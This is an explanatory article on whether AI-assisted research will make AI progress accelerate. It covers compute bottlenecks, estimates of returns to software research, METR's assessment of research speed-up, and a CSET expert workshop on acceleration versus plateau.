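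An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute was already scarce there in the summer. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips working on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. If the company had been short of ideas or of people to carry them out, more of those chips would have stood idle. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which summarizes the Anthropic study, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The two findings are consistent if compute is scarce but companies can still buy more of it. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

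### The returns to software research

The outcome of the growth equation depends on whether *a*, which measures how much greater ability helps with research, exceeds *b*, which measures how fast the difficulty rises. Compute bottlenecks lower *a*. If AI does all the research labour, and doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, *a* is 1 when only labour matters and 0.55 under Greenblatt's formula with a fixed stock of chips.

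Economists estimate *b* as 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including chess programs (about 0.8) and computer vision (about 1.4). In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

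For computer vision, an *r* of 1.4 gives a *b* of about 0.71. This leads to an explosion if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.55, each doubling takes longer than the last, and *r* would have to be above 1.8 to prevent that. The chess estimate gives no explosion in either case. Davidson and Houlden's range is so wide that the top gives an explosion even with the compute bottleneck and the bottom gives a slowdown even without it. These estimates also come from a period when companies bought more chips as they hired more people, so some of the progress that economists credit to labour may be due to compute.

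Progress could be fast even without an explosion. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies the research input by about 1.6 a year under Greenblatt's formula even if labour stays the same. With *a* at 0.55 and *r* at 1.4, this growth in compute would eventually make efficiency grow about twentyfold a year. With *r* at 1.2, efficiency would grow less than sixfold a year. The difference between these values of *r* is so small that no existing data could reliably detect it. Compute also can't triple every year forever.

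METR's doubling doesn't settle the value of *a* − *b* either. Suppose coding agents made research twice as fast in 2026 and then stopped improving at it. Progress would continue at the new pace for a while and then slow as ideas became harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model has to speed up research further, by more than the rising difficulty slows it down. Cotra says in the subtitle that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", and the dispute is over whether it does. There is a little evidence that it does. On dprkay's reading, the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two only recently, but dprkay also says this could just be noise.

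### What experts disagree about

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop of experts on these questions. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, reports that the experts agreed that companies already use AI to speed up their research and will use it more. They disagreed about whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. CSET warned that new data might not resolve this disagreement, because the experts hold different assumptions about how AI research works and would interpret the same data differently.

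The reaction to METR's assessment has followed this pattern quite closely. People can accept every figure METR published and still disagree about what a doubling means. Someone who believes research mostly consists of trying many ideas will see it as the start of runaway acceleration, because agents can try almost any number of them, while a person who thinks progress depends on a few large experiments will see a one-time gain from easier coding.

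Some measurements could still count against one view or another. If Anthropic's pace doubled again while research compute grew no faster than before, the late arrival of reasoning training could not explain it, and a strict compute bottleneck would look much less likely. If agents' share of the work kept rising but the index stayed on a straight line, as DeepMind's has, that would favour the plateau. Kwa suggests looking at how researchers divide their time. Those who have almost entirely stopped coding are probably waiting on something that code can't replace. A laboratory could also repeat METR's comparison of an old and a new model on its own real projects, and count how many improvements from each group end up in the next model.

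Ten months before METR's report, CSET recommended that companies collect indicators of this kind more systematically and complained that the public depends on patchy, voluntary releases. The companies have since started to publish figures on tokens, code and success rates, but data on how quickly their algorithms are improving is still mostly confidential.
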